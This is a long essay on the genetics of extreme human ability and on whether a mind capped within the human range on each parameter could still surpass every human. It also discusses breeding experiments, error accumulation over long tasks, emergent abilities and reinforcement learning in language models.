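Lykken, Bouchard and colleagues (1992) made the best argument that extreme ability has different genetic causes from ordinary ability. In *Emergenesis*, they proposed that some traits depend on a whole configuration of genes rather than on the sum of their effects. They found that identical twins who had grown up apart shared surprising personal quirks that didn't seem to run in families. More speculatively, they suggested that genius might work the same way.

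A configuration has its effect only when it is complete, so having nine of ten required genetic variants is no better than having none. Suppose a talent needs ten particular variants on different chromosomes, and 30% of people have each one. By chance, about one person in 170,000 would have all ten, or some 47,000 people alive today. That person's identical twin would have all ten too, but a fraternal twin might have only about a one in a thousand chance of having them if the person had a single copy of each. Lykken's *The Genetics of Genius* quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wrote that genius, if it is at all hereditary, winks "on and off through the gene pool".

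The evolutionary argument against X-Men doesn't rule out such a talent, because a combination of genetic variants can arise without natural selection favoring that combination. The variants could have spread for unrelated reasons and happen to work well together.

Geniuses can come from undistinguished families. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, was the son of a clerk in a cloth shop. Such cases impressed Lykken, but ordinary inheritance, in which each favourable variant simply adds a little to ability, also predicts them. The Swedish high scorers' brothers were, on average, about 41% as far above the mean as the high scorers were. If the same ratio held further out, the brothers of someone at +4 SD would average an IQ of about 125, and only about one in 200 of them would reach +4 SD. Most families of geniuses would then contain just one genius.

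Twins offer a better test. If configurations mattered a lot, fraternal twins should be less than half as similar as identical twins. Haworth and colleagues found that they were nearly three-quarters as similar. Shakeshaft and colleagues also found no sign of configurations, among high scorers or across the whole sample.

Two things could have hidden the effect. Married couples' intelligence scores correlate at about 0.40, which makes their children more alike genetically than the simple calculation assumes. Shakeshaft and colleagues acknowledge that this could conceal configurations at the top if very able people are especially likely to marry one another, and they knew of no study that had checked. Growing up together also makes fraternal twins more alike. In a 2006 paper, Lykken pointed to at least two traits for which identical twins reared apart were strongly correlated while fraternal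 twins reared apart were hardly correlated. Fraternal twins reared together were about half as similar as identical ones, so an ordinary twin study would have missed the pattern. This criticism of the method is fair, but twins reared apart are so rare that the main study found only 56 fraternal pairs, and a correlation from a sample that small can easily be wrong by 0.2 or more.

Narrow talents may be more likely than general intelligence to be emergenic. For *The heritability of aptitude and exceptional talent across different domains* (2009), Anna Vinkhuyzen and colleagues asked 1,685 pairs of Dutch twins aged 12 to 24 to rate their own skills in nine fields, including music, chess and mathematics. Heritability ranged from 32% to 71% for ordinary aptitude and from 50% to 92% for exceptional talent. Some of the genetic influence on aptitude was non-additive, meaning the effect of one variant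 depended on others. That supports Lykken's idea that combinations matter, but it doesn't show a genetic break between talented people and everyone else, because the combinations mattered within the ordinary range. The self-ratings may also overstate talent, since a teenager who calls themselves exceptional at chess might just be the best player at their school.

Studies of child prodigies suggest a different kind of discontinuity. In 2012 Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach tested eight prodigies. All eight were in the top 1% for working memory, although their IQs ranged from 108 to 147. Three had been diagnosed with autism. In 2015 Ruthsatz and colleagues looked for DNA that prodigies shared with their autistic relatives, and in five families they found a link to a region of chromosome 1.

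A region that strongly affected both prodigious talent and autism would be evidence against continuity, but this result is weak. The analysis assumed that the two traits had the same genetic cause, and the region contains hundreds of genes, but the researchers couldn't single out any of them. The study also covered only five families, and no large replication seems to exist. The finding doesn't support Lykken's theory either. The researchers could detect the link only because the traits ran in these families, and emergenic traits tend not to run in families.

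### The missing heritability

All this evidence depends on estimates of genetic influence that researchers still dispute. Twin studies usually put the heritability of intelligence at around 50%, but Savage, Jansen, Stringer and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, could attribute only 19% of the differences in intelligence to common variants. Geneticists call this gap "missing heritability". In a smaller sample, Plomin, Haworth and colleagues (2013), in *Common DNA Markers Can Account for More Than Half*, found a much smaller gap when they compared DNA and twin estimates for the same 12-year-olds. Rare variants, which the usual DNA chips mostly miss, could explain some of the rest. Twin estimates could also be too high, for instance if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

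Even 19% may overstate the direct effect of genes. In *Heritability*, Steven Byrnes quotes an old thought experiment about a society that despises red-haired children. Their families neglect them and their schools discriminate against them, so they do badly on IQ tests. A researcher would find that genes for red hair predicted low scores, though those genes affected the brain only through other people's behaviour. Parents can produce a similar illusion because they pass on half of their genes and also provide the home. A variant that makes parents read more to their children may appear to make the children clever directly.

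Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so the genetic differences between siblings are random too. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues used this method on about 178,000 siblings. The apparent genetic effects on years of education shrank by nearly half, and those on cognitive test scores shrank by less. Since 2024 the geneticist Sasha Gusev has argued from such studies that the direct heritability of intelligence is well below the twin estimates. Defenders of the twin estimates reply that short or unreliable tests make genetic effects look smaller than they are.

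Whole-genome sequencing has narrowed part of the dispute. In November 2025, Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues published results from the complete genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. Averaged over 34 traits, most of them physical, variants in the genome accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants contributed 68% and rare ones 20%. So for many traits, heritability had seemed to be missing because earlier studies had not measured enough of the genome. But the study compared unrelated people, so it could not separate direct genetic effects from those of family background, and its average is weak evidence about intelligence in particular.

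The dispute matters a great deal for estimating how much genes influence intelligence, but much less for choosing between continuity and discontinuity. The twin studies used the same methods for high scorers and everyone else, so an error that inflated both heritability estimates by a similar amount would not undermine the comparison. Lower heritability also would not make it more likely that a single genetic variant produces geniuses.

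Zabaneh's genetic correlation of 0.86 is more vulnerable to confounding by family background. The gifted participants took part in a talent search, which parents with more education or money may be more likely to know about. Genetic variants that are common in such families could also predict test scores in the general population through the children's upbringing. The correlation would then partly reflect social advantages, and it might overstate the overlap in genes that directly affect the brain.

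A much better test would be to sequence the whole genomes of extremely high scorers and their siblings. The siblings would have similar ancestry and homes, and sequencing would detect mutations that no chip includes. If a few genes had a very large effect, rare variants in them should appear repeatedly in the high scorers but not in their less gifted siblings. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, so a very rare genetic cause of genius remains possible, though there is no good evidence for one.

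## Can a mind stay in the human range on every parameter and still exceed every human?

If high ability comes from a great many small influences, as the genetic evidence suggests, probably nobody has ever had all of them in their favour. A designer could set them all favourably while keeping every parameter within the human range. Simple arithmetic suggests that even moderately good settings on every parameter could produce a mind far more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

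### The sum of 25 good settings

Suppose that ability is the sum of 25 equally important parameters that vary independently, so that someone with a large memory span is no more likely than anyone else to learn fast. A designer caps each parameter at +2 SD, a level that one person in 44 reaches. Miller and Penke (2006), in *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, put average adult brain volume at 1,261 cubic centimetres with an SD of 104. The cap for brain volume would therefore be a modest one, at about 1,469 cubic centimetres, or 16% above average.

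The ability of the best permitted mind follows in three steps:

1. All 25 of its parameters are at +2, so its total is 25 × 2 = 50 above the average person's.
2. People's totals vary much less than that, because anyone's good and bad values mostly cancel out. For independent quantities, the variances (the squares of the SDs) add up. Each parameter has a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 25 and an SD of √25 = 5.
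3. The mind is therefore 50 ÷ 5 = 10 SD above average.

With *n* parameters and a cap of *c*, the same steps give *nc*/√*n*, or *c*√*n*. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²³ would reach +10 SD, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Yet none of this mind's settings is remarkable. About 44% of people have at least one of the 25 parameters above +2 SD, so the limit would exclude them while allowing a mind that exceeds every human.

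Lowering the cap doesn't help much. To limit the best permitted mind to +6 SD, a level about eight people alive reach, the designer would have to lower the cap to 1.2 SD, which 95% of people exceed on at least one parameter. With 100 parameters, the cap would have to be 0.6 SD, and probably no one alive would stay within it on every parameter.

Nobody knows how many parameters human ability depends on, but brain size offers a rough check. If ability were the sum of *n* equal and independent parameters, each would correlate with it at 1/√*n*. The correlation of 0.28 that Deary and colleagues report for brain volume implies about 13 parameters, and capping each at +2 SD would then allow a mind at about +7 SD. The older and much smaller studies that Miller and Penke collected average 0.42, which implies about six parameters and +4.8 SD. Both figures assume that brain volume is a typical parameter,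 which it may not be. If a few parameters account for most of the variation in ability, the rest add little and the best permitted mind is less extreme.

### When parameters rise together

The parameters may also be correlated. If every pair correlates at *r*, each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs adds 2*r* to the variance of people's totals, which becomes *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*. For 25 parameters and *r* = 0.3, the variance is 25 + 180 = 205, so the SD is 14.3 and the best permitted mind is 50 ÷ 14.3 = 3.5 SD above average. In general, the best permitted mind is *c*√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)) SD above average.

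The machine's total is 50 in both cases, but when good values tend to occur together, far more people have many of them. At +3.5 SD, about two million people alive would be as able as the machine. The table shows how far above average the best permitted mind would be with a cap of +2 SD.

| Number of parameters | Independent | Correlated at 0.1 | Correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6.3 SD | +4.6 SD | +3.3 SD |
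| 25 | +10 SD | +5.4 SD | +3.5 SD |
| 100 | +20 SD | +6.1 SD | +3.6 SD |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding more parameters soon makes almost no difference, because the overall score can never exceed *c*/√*r*, or about +3.7 SD for a cap of +2 SD. But the score is still proportional to the cap. About 250,000 people alive are above +4 SD on any given parameter, so a designer could reasonably count +4 SD as within the human range. With 25 parameters, that cap would allow a mind with an overall score of +7 SD, higher than any human's.

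A per-parameter limit might work if the parameters are strongly correlated and the cap is low. People's scores on different mental tests correlate substantially, but this is weak evidence that the underlying parameters do. Two tests can correlate because both depend on working memory, even if working memory is unrelated to the brain's other parameters. Even if two parameters do correlate in people, the cause may be something like good health in childhood, which affects both, and the designer of a machine can still set them separately.

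### Distance from the human cloud

A joint limit could cap a mind's distance from the human average in a space with one dimension for each parameter. If the parameters are independent, this distance is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter values. For 25 parameters, a typical person is about √25 = 5 units from the average, and nearly everyone is between 3.5 and 6.5. The mind with every parameter at +2 is √(25 × 4) = 10 units away. Fewer than one person in ten billion would be that far from the average, so a limit set to the human range of distances would exclude this mind.

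When parameters are correlated, the distance has to give more weight to unusual combinations, such as the 40-kilogram adult who is 2.1 metres tall. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) describes people's scores on a set of mental tests as filling an ellipsoid, a stretched cloud, because the scores are positively correlated. A mind that is good at everything lies along the cloud's long axis, so it is less unusual than it would be in a round cloud. At a correlation of 0.3, the mind with every parameter at +2 is only 3.5 units from the centre. A joint limit would correctly allow it, since millions of people are as able.

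But distance alone is a poor safeguard. If the parameters are again independent, a mind at +1 SD on all 25 is 5 units from the centre, as far as a typical person, but its ability is 25 ÷ 5 = +5 SD, which one person in 3.5 million reaches. Some of a typical person's deviations raise ability and others lower it, whereas all of this mind's deviations raise it. A limit on distance allows ability up to the same number of SDs, so a limit of 8 units would allow a mind at +8 SD. A joint limit would have to restrict the total of the deviations as well as the distance, and the designer could do that only by knowing how each parameter affects ability.

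### Ten thousand genetic variants

Hsu, a physicist who also works on genetics, applied the same reasoning to human genes. He assumed that about 10,000 variants influence intelligence and that their effects roughly add up. One SD of ability then corresponds to about √10,000 = 100 extra favourable variants. Hsu suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been at +6 SD, with about 600 more favourable variants than average. Someone with nearly all 10,000 would be at about +100 SD.

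That figure is too high, because the average person already has many of the favourable variants. Elsewhere in the same notes, Hsu uses a more careful model in which each unfavourable variant has a frequency of 10%. The average person has about 1,000 of them, someone at +3 SD has about 900, and someone at −3 SD has about 1,100. One SD is then worth about 32 variants, so a person with no unfavourable variants would be at about +30 SD. Even if only 1,000 variants mattered in total, the same calculation would give about +10 SD.

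In this model the +30 SD person has the most common variant in each of the 10,000 places. A per-parameter limit on genes could therefore require the most common human value everywhere and still allow a mind far beyond any in history. The level at which a designer applies the limit matters a great deal, because a mind with an average memory span and learning rate would be roughly average, while a genome with the most common variant in every place would be far from typical.

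The estimate of 10,000 is shaky. Hsu got it by comparing pairs of people and counting how many more genetic differences there were when their scores were further apart. He found about 40 extra differences per SD, but any two people in his sample differed at 261,000 of the places measured, give or take 1,500, and he had data on only a few thousand people. By his own estimate, the remaining error was larger than 40 differences. Still, researchers have since linked 12,111 variants to height, which suggests that he had the right order of magnitude, at least for height.

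### Selecting embryos repeatedly

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much of this potential parents could obtain by choosing between embryos. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the genetic differences between a couple's embryos have an SD of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by 11.5 points on average. The gains diminish quickly as the number of embryos grows. On the same assumptions, the best of 100 would be only 18.8 points above average.

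These figures assume that a DNA test identifies the best embryo perfectly. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the maximum gain from tests based on common variants at 9 points for the best of ten, and the gain from 2016 tests at about 3. After allowing for embryos that don't survive the process, it estimates that real patients would have gained less than one point. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Sasha Gusev simulated 100,000 families and got an upper limit of about 6 points. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) reports that companies already sell this kind of selection and that Hsu co-founded one of them.

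One round of selection therefore leaves a child well within the human range. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Each round would combine favourable variants from different embryos. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from ten rounds of choosing the best of ten at under 130 IQ points, or nearly 9 SD. They expected diminishing returns, and warned that to avoid harm from inbreeding, the programme would need many donors or would have to devote some of its selection to removing harmful recessive variants.

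Nobody can yet run repeated rounds of embryo selection in humans. The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. Gwern adds that the effects of pushing a trait up by many standard deviations are unclear. But plant and animal breeders have been doing something similar, more slowly, for over a century.

### What breeding has achieved

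In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the amount of oil in its kernels, sowing seed from the oiliest plants in one line and the least oily in another. After more than 100 generations, the lines differed by about 32 times the original SD, according to a review by the geneticist James Crow that Hsu quotes. Most of that difference came from the high line, because the original maize was about 5% oil and the low line soon had almost none left to lose. The high line rose above 20%, roughly 25 SD above where it started, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) reports that it was still responding to selection.

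*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of DNA contributed to the gap, none accounting for more than 2% of it. The lines also still had variation left. When researchers reversed the selection in the low line after 48 generations, its oil content rose again quickly, according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*.

New mutations could have arisen over a hundred generations, so the original plants may not have contained every variant that the high line needed. In another long experiment, researchers in Virginia bred chickens for high or low body weight. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* attributes about 40% of the response to confirmed variants from the starting population. Recombining existing variants evidently produced much of the response, but perhaps not all of it.

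Oil content and weight are much simpler than intelligence, since a kernel doesn't need to solve problems to store more oil. In the best-known attempt to breed directly for learning, the gains levelled off sooner. In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding one line of "bright" rats that made few errors in a maze and another line that made many. By the seventh generation the two lines hardly overlapped, but further selection did little to widen the gap, and the bright rats had no general advantage on other tests.

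More recent experiments selected guppies for brain size instead. Researchers started with three groups of 75 pairs, let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size (*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*). By the fifth generation, the gap was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*).

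In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested the fish after two generations. They put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always gave food at the same number. Then they showed the cards without food and recorded which way each fish swam first. Large-brained females learned the rule better than small-brained ones, but also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

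Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the small-brained fish might simply have been less hungry, or that the large-brained ones might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the trials and all ate every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues later reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014) that large-brained males learned a maze faster. But when researchers repeatedly switched which choice brought food, brain size did not predict how the fish approached learning, so the advantage may not extend to every task.

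The guppy experiment shows that changing one parameter by an ordinary amount can improve learning. But the 9% gap in brain size was small, close to the SD of human brain volume (about 8%), so the experiment doesn't show that breeding can push learning far beyond its starting range. No experiment has yet pushed a mental ability as far beyond its starting range as the Illinois breeders pushed oil content.

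### Adding up effects outside the observed range

The calculations all assume that effects keep adding up, which human data can't establish. In Hsu's more careful model, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants. If ability stopped improving once someone had fewer than 800, researchers couldn't detect this from data on living people.

Hsu himself explains why genetic effects could look additive even if genes interact strongly. When two unfavourable variants each have a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of genomes have both, so their interaction contributes little to the differences between people. An engineered genome or mind could combine values that almost never occur together in nature, so interactions that hardly matter in people might matter a lot there.

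Interactions can also work in the designer's favour. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that gene interactions speed up the response to selection if favourable variants strengthen one another's effects, and slow it down if the variants weaken one another's effects. In the simulations in *Family-based selection*, gene interactions slowed progress, but after 100 generations populations with and without them had reached similar levels. The simulated trait was how much individuals vary, so the result is only a loose guide to intelligence.

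Some departures from simple addition make the per-parameter limit worse at keeping the whole mind within the human range. Suppose a mind is only as good as its weakest parameter. With 25 independent parameters, a typical person's weakest is at about −2 SD, and even the luckiest of 8 billion people would have a weakest parameter of only about +0.25 SD. A mind with all 25 at +2 SD would beat everybody, even though each parameter is within the human range. It might not be spectacularly powerful, since none of its parts is.

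The limit is most plausible if good settings conflict. If fast learning makes memories less stable, a mind at +2 SD on both may be no better than average. Some parameters may also work best at a middle value, so that raising them further would do harm. The designer's best combination would then be less extreme than +2 SD on every parameter, though it could still be one that no person has.

Genes often affect several traits at once, which creates conflicts of another kind. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that the large-brained guppies also differed in temperament. The males differed in their sexual traits too. Human brain size may have comparable costs. Miller and Penke found that it has less genetic variation, relative to its average, than any other organ volume they compared, which could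 mean that natural selection has worked against both small and large brains. Costs like the guppies' smaller guts don't matter for a machine, but a change in temperament might. A designer who selected only for ability could get a mind that also wants different things or takes more risks, and checking that its ability was within a limit would not reveal that.

### Removing faults

There may also be a limit to how far such a mind could exceed humans. If Grace is right that the most capable people have better-built copies of the same design, combining the best human value for every parameter would only correct flaws in how that design is built, and the design itself would still limit performance.

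Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. Artificial networks usually need to be many times larger to become noticeably better, yet people differ greatly in ability even though hardly any healthy adult's brain is twice the size of another's. One explanation is that people differ in ability mainly because some have more harmful mutations than others. Millidge guesses that these mutations make the brain's signals noisier, which would have little effect on recognising an object at a glance but a large effect on long chains of reasoning, where errors accumulate. A brain with none of these mutations would have an "ideal" IQ, well above any ever observed. Repeated embryo selection would bring smaller and smaller gains as it approached that level, unless it also made brains much bigger.

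In Hsu's data, two people with below-average scores tended to differ at more places in the genome than two people with above-average scores. We would expect this if low scores come from rare faults, since two people rarely have the same ones. Hill notes that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction generally respond to selection faster downward than upward, probably because natural selection has already pushed them most of the way up. If intelligence is such a trait, maize oil is a misleading precedent, because natural selection did not favor making as much oil as possible in wild plants.

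Such a ceiling limits how far a humanlike mind could exceed people, but it does not keep the mind within the human range, because even the ablest people probably carry some faults. If effects kept adding up, Hsu's figures would put a mind without faults at about +30 SD. If the gains faded quickly, it might be only slightly better than von Neumann. Nobody can measure which is closer to the truth. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains his proposal to make such a person by "spell-checking" a genome to remove its mutations. The builder of a humanlike mind might do the same by accident, by giving every small component its normal human value.

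## When does a difference of degree produce a new ability?

A slightly more reliable mind can finish long tasks that another mind almost never finishes. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰), while someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). A test of single steps would show a gap of only 9 percentage points between them.

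The second person has a qualitatively new ability only if the first would keep failing even with unlimited time and practice, and often the first would eventually succeed. Someone who can recognise a correct result could start again after each failure, and would need 194 attempts on average. That is practical for a ten-minute puzzle but not for a five-year research project. Checking each step works much better. If someone who gets 90% of steps right notices nine in ten of their errors and redoes those steps, 98.9% of the steps they keep are right (0.9 ÷ 0.91), for about 10% more work plus the time spent checking.

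| Steps right | Completes 10 steps | Completes 50 steps | Completes 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 90%, catching nine in ten errors | 90% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

People use written notes, colleagues and test runs in this way, which is how error-prone engineers build reliable aircraft. Checking doesn't help if nobody can tell a good step from a bad one until the end, or if there is no second attempt, as in many negotiations. It also fails when errors are systematic, because someone who has misunderstood a rule will check their work against the same misunderstanding.

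Going from 90% to 99% also means making a tenth as many errors, and nobody has shown that an ordinary change to a single parameter of a brain would achieve that.

### Apes and people

People can do many things that chimpanzees can't, and much of the difference may come from the size of their brains. In 2009 a team that included the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved the brains of four men, counted cell nuclei in small samples, and estimated an average of 86 billion neurons per brain. A chimpanzee has roughly a third as many. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay much the same size as brains grow larger across species, and the human brain has about as many neurons as Herculano-Houzel would expect in any primate brain of that size.

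Neuron number can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that carries out much of the brain's reasoning. The human cortex has about 16 billion. A 2014 study, which used a different counting method, estimated 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale. If that estimate is right, the number of neurons in the cortex isn't enough to explain why people do algebra and whales don't.

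Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that human intelligence comes from a general increase in how much information the brain can process. A learner who can hold more of a pattern in mind can find rules that would not fit into a smaller memory, so a difference of degree produces differences in kind. They think experiments that seem to show a special human talent for language or social learning often just show that people process more information in every task.

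Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human and animal minds differ in kind, because only people reason about abstract relations, such as sameness, independently of how things look. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to distinguish a screen of 16 identical icons from a screen of 16 different ones. But they get worse as researchers remove icons, and do badly when only two are left, whereas most people find two icons as easy as 16. Penn and his colleagues concluded that the animals respond to the amount of variety on the screen and have no concept of "same".

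The two sides agree that people have abilities other animals lack, but disagree about the cause. Failures like the baboons' don't show that a larger capacity could never produce the missing concept. The neuron counts fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's account better, but that account is hard to test without a measure of capacity that works equally well for every species.

If they are right, changing the amount of something in a mind can produce qualitatively new abilities. But the change in this case, a tripling of the number of neurons, was far outside the human range, at about 11 SD on the logarithmic scale that Grace used for brain size. If Penn and his colleagues are right, the change also required new machinery, which a designer who kept to the human plan would not add. So neither account implies that a change within the human range would produce comparable new abilities, though Cantlon and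 Piantadosi's account is a reason to worry about a designer who considers doubling or tripling a parameter a modest change.

The anthropologist Dwight Read suggested in 2008 that a much smaller increase could have been decisive if it crossed a threshold. He argued that chimpanzees can keep only two, or at most three, ideas in working memory. Cracking a nut with stones involves three objects (the nut, a hammer and an anvil), and some wild chimpanzees never learn to do it. Recursion, applying a rule to its own result, needs more working memory. To work out who "my mother's brother's wife" is, a person has to identify the mother, then her brother, then his wife. In Read's view, our ancestors could not think this way until their working memory expanded.

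The threshold may be less sharp than Read thought. In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that monkeys could learn to arrange brackets in nested order, although they needed more training than people. But if thresholds of this kind exist, one could lie just above the longest human memory span, and no study of people would reveal it. Writing things down wouldn't necessarily make up for a shorter span, because paper stores the parts of an idea but doesn't help anyone consider them all at once.

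Very small genetic changes can also change a parameter a lot. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that only humans have, arose as a partial copy of an older gene, and a change to one letter of its DNA altered the protein it makes. In 2015, Marta Florio and colleagues introduced it into mouse embryos. The cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied, and in about half the cases the normally smooth cortex developed folds. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues found that the gene enlarged the cortex of marmoset fetuses, but they ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved. In a 2021 study, adult mice with the gene had more flexible memories, which improved an ability mice already have. These experiments are evidence that one gene can substantially change the supply of neurons, but not that the extra neurons produce a new ability.

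### Why do people differ so much?

Brain size varies much less within our species. In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Millidge asks why people still differ greatly in ability, when artificial networks improve only slowly as they grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of weights in a language model lowered its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only about 5%. By Miller and Penke's figures, a brain 3 SD above average in size is about 1.7 times as large as one 3 SD below. If brains followed the same scaling law, the larger one's loss would be only 4% lower.

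Yet Millidge attributes most intellectual advances to people with IQs three standard deviations above the mean, while people three standard deviations below it find even simple intellectual tasks very hard. Brain size correlates only modestly with test scores. Millidge considers four explanations.

First, a tiny reduction in loss might make many more tasks possible. Small differences in reliability could add up over many steps, but not by enough if errors fell by only 4%. Someone who gets 98% of steps right completes 36% of 50-step tasks, and would complete 38% with 4% fewer errors. However, loss is not an error rate. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can always predict the next word, so a 4% cut in total loss could be a much larger cut in the avoidable part.

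The second explanation is that the differences only look large. Test designers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer, which hides how much people have in common. This would fit the findings on the gifted cohorts, who mostly did familiar things more often. Millidge thinks this is part of the answer but doubts that it explains why some people can make technological advances and others can't.

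The third is that harmful mutations add noise, which would do the most damage in long chains of reasoning. Halving the errors of someone who gets 98% of steps right would raise their chance of getting 50 steps in a row right from 36% to 61%. Noise would also lengthen reaction times, because a noisy brain has to gather evidence for longer to be confident. People with higher scores do tend to react faster. Mutations might also affect how densely neurons are packed, in which case skull size would be a poor guide to their number.

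The fourth possibility is that cleverer people's brains have a better architecture, whose performance improves faster with size. Millidge finds this unlikely, because brain scans would probably show such large differences, and separate architectures should produce distinct groups of people rather than a bell curve of intelligence. These two objections might not apply to differences in fine wiring.

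Millidge favours a mixture of the first and third explanations, with a little of the second. One reader suggested another explanation, that people might learn with slightly different settings. The connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens depending on which fires first and by how many milliseconds, and many genes could slightly alter that timing rule. Millidge agreed that this was a better explanation than architecture, since settings can vary continuously. Large artificial networks usually tolerate small changes in their settings, but Millidge suggested that brains might be more sensitive to them. People also partly choose what they learn from, so a small early advantage could lead to more practice and a larger advantage later.

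The same reader thought differences in motivation mattered at least as much, because a child who rotates shapes in their head whenever bored will get very good at it. Millidge largely disagreed, because people differ in general intelligence even after allowing for their interests. Another reader compared two human brains to two networks trained with slightly randomised settings on computers with different faults. Differences between species are easier to see, because averaging over many animals removes most of this noise.

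If noise or learning settings cause most of the differences, a designer could improve a machine a lot with small adjustments, without giving it a larger brain. The same adjustments should achieve much less if the differences only look large.

### Sudden jumps in larger networks

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply in the larger versions. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model has to get every digit right, its score is roughly the chance of getting one digit right raised to the power of the number of digits, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden jump.

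The same thing happens in the 50-step calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the underlying improvement could be gradual, but its practical effect can still be sudden, because an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. The models in the dispute also differed in size by factors of ten or more, so we can learn little from them about differences as small as those between people.

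### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have since asked whether training gives new abilities to a network of fixed size. Companies first train a base model to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful responses more likely. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming, but the model may only have become more consistent.

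To find out, researchers give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, 256 attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. A problem that the base model can solve in a few hundred attempts was already within its abilities.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version in 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's working on the 25 hardest grade-school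 problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Training that makes it always solve one and never the other raises its average from 10% to 50%, but it can now solve only one of them. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard RL made 5.4% of problems newly solvable but left the model unable to solve another 6.3% that the base model could solve.

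Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the RL methods of the time. They also found that a model could learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, so the network itself had room for more ability.

### Cases where it does

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles for thousands of steps, far longer than most earlier experiments. The model improved most where the base model had been weakest, and it solved some puzzles that the base model had failed in every attempt.

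When the training problems are this varied, it is hard to tell what the model learned and which problems it learned it from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore used puzzles based on an old game about sorting robots. The solutions had to be written in a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen them before. On one family of puzzles, a base model with 4 billion weights solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL didn't help, because the model never solved a problem and so never received a reward.

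The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems completely, so they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The base model's 12,800 failures imply that its success rate was very probably below 0.03%, so this was much more than a gain in consistency.

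In other experiments, the trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed an unfamiliar approach. Models had the same weakness on *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of maths tests, where their accuracy was near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

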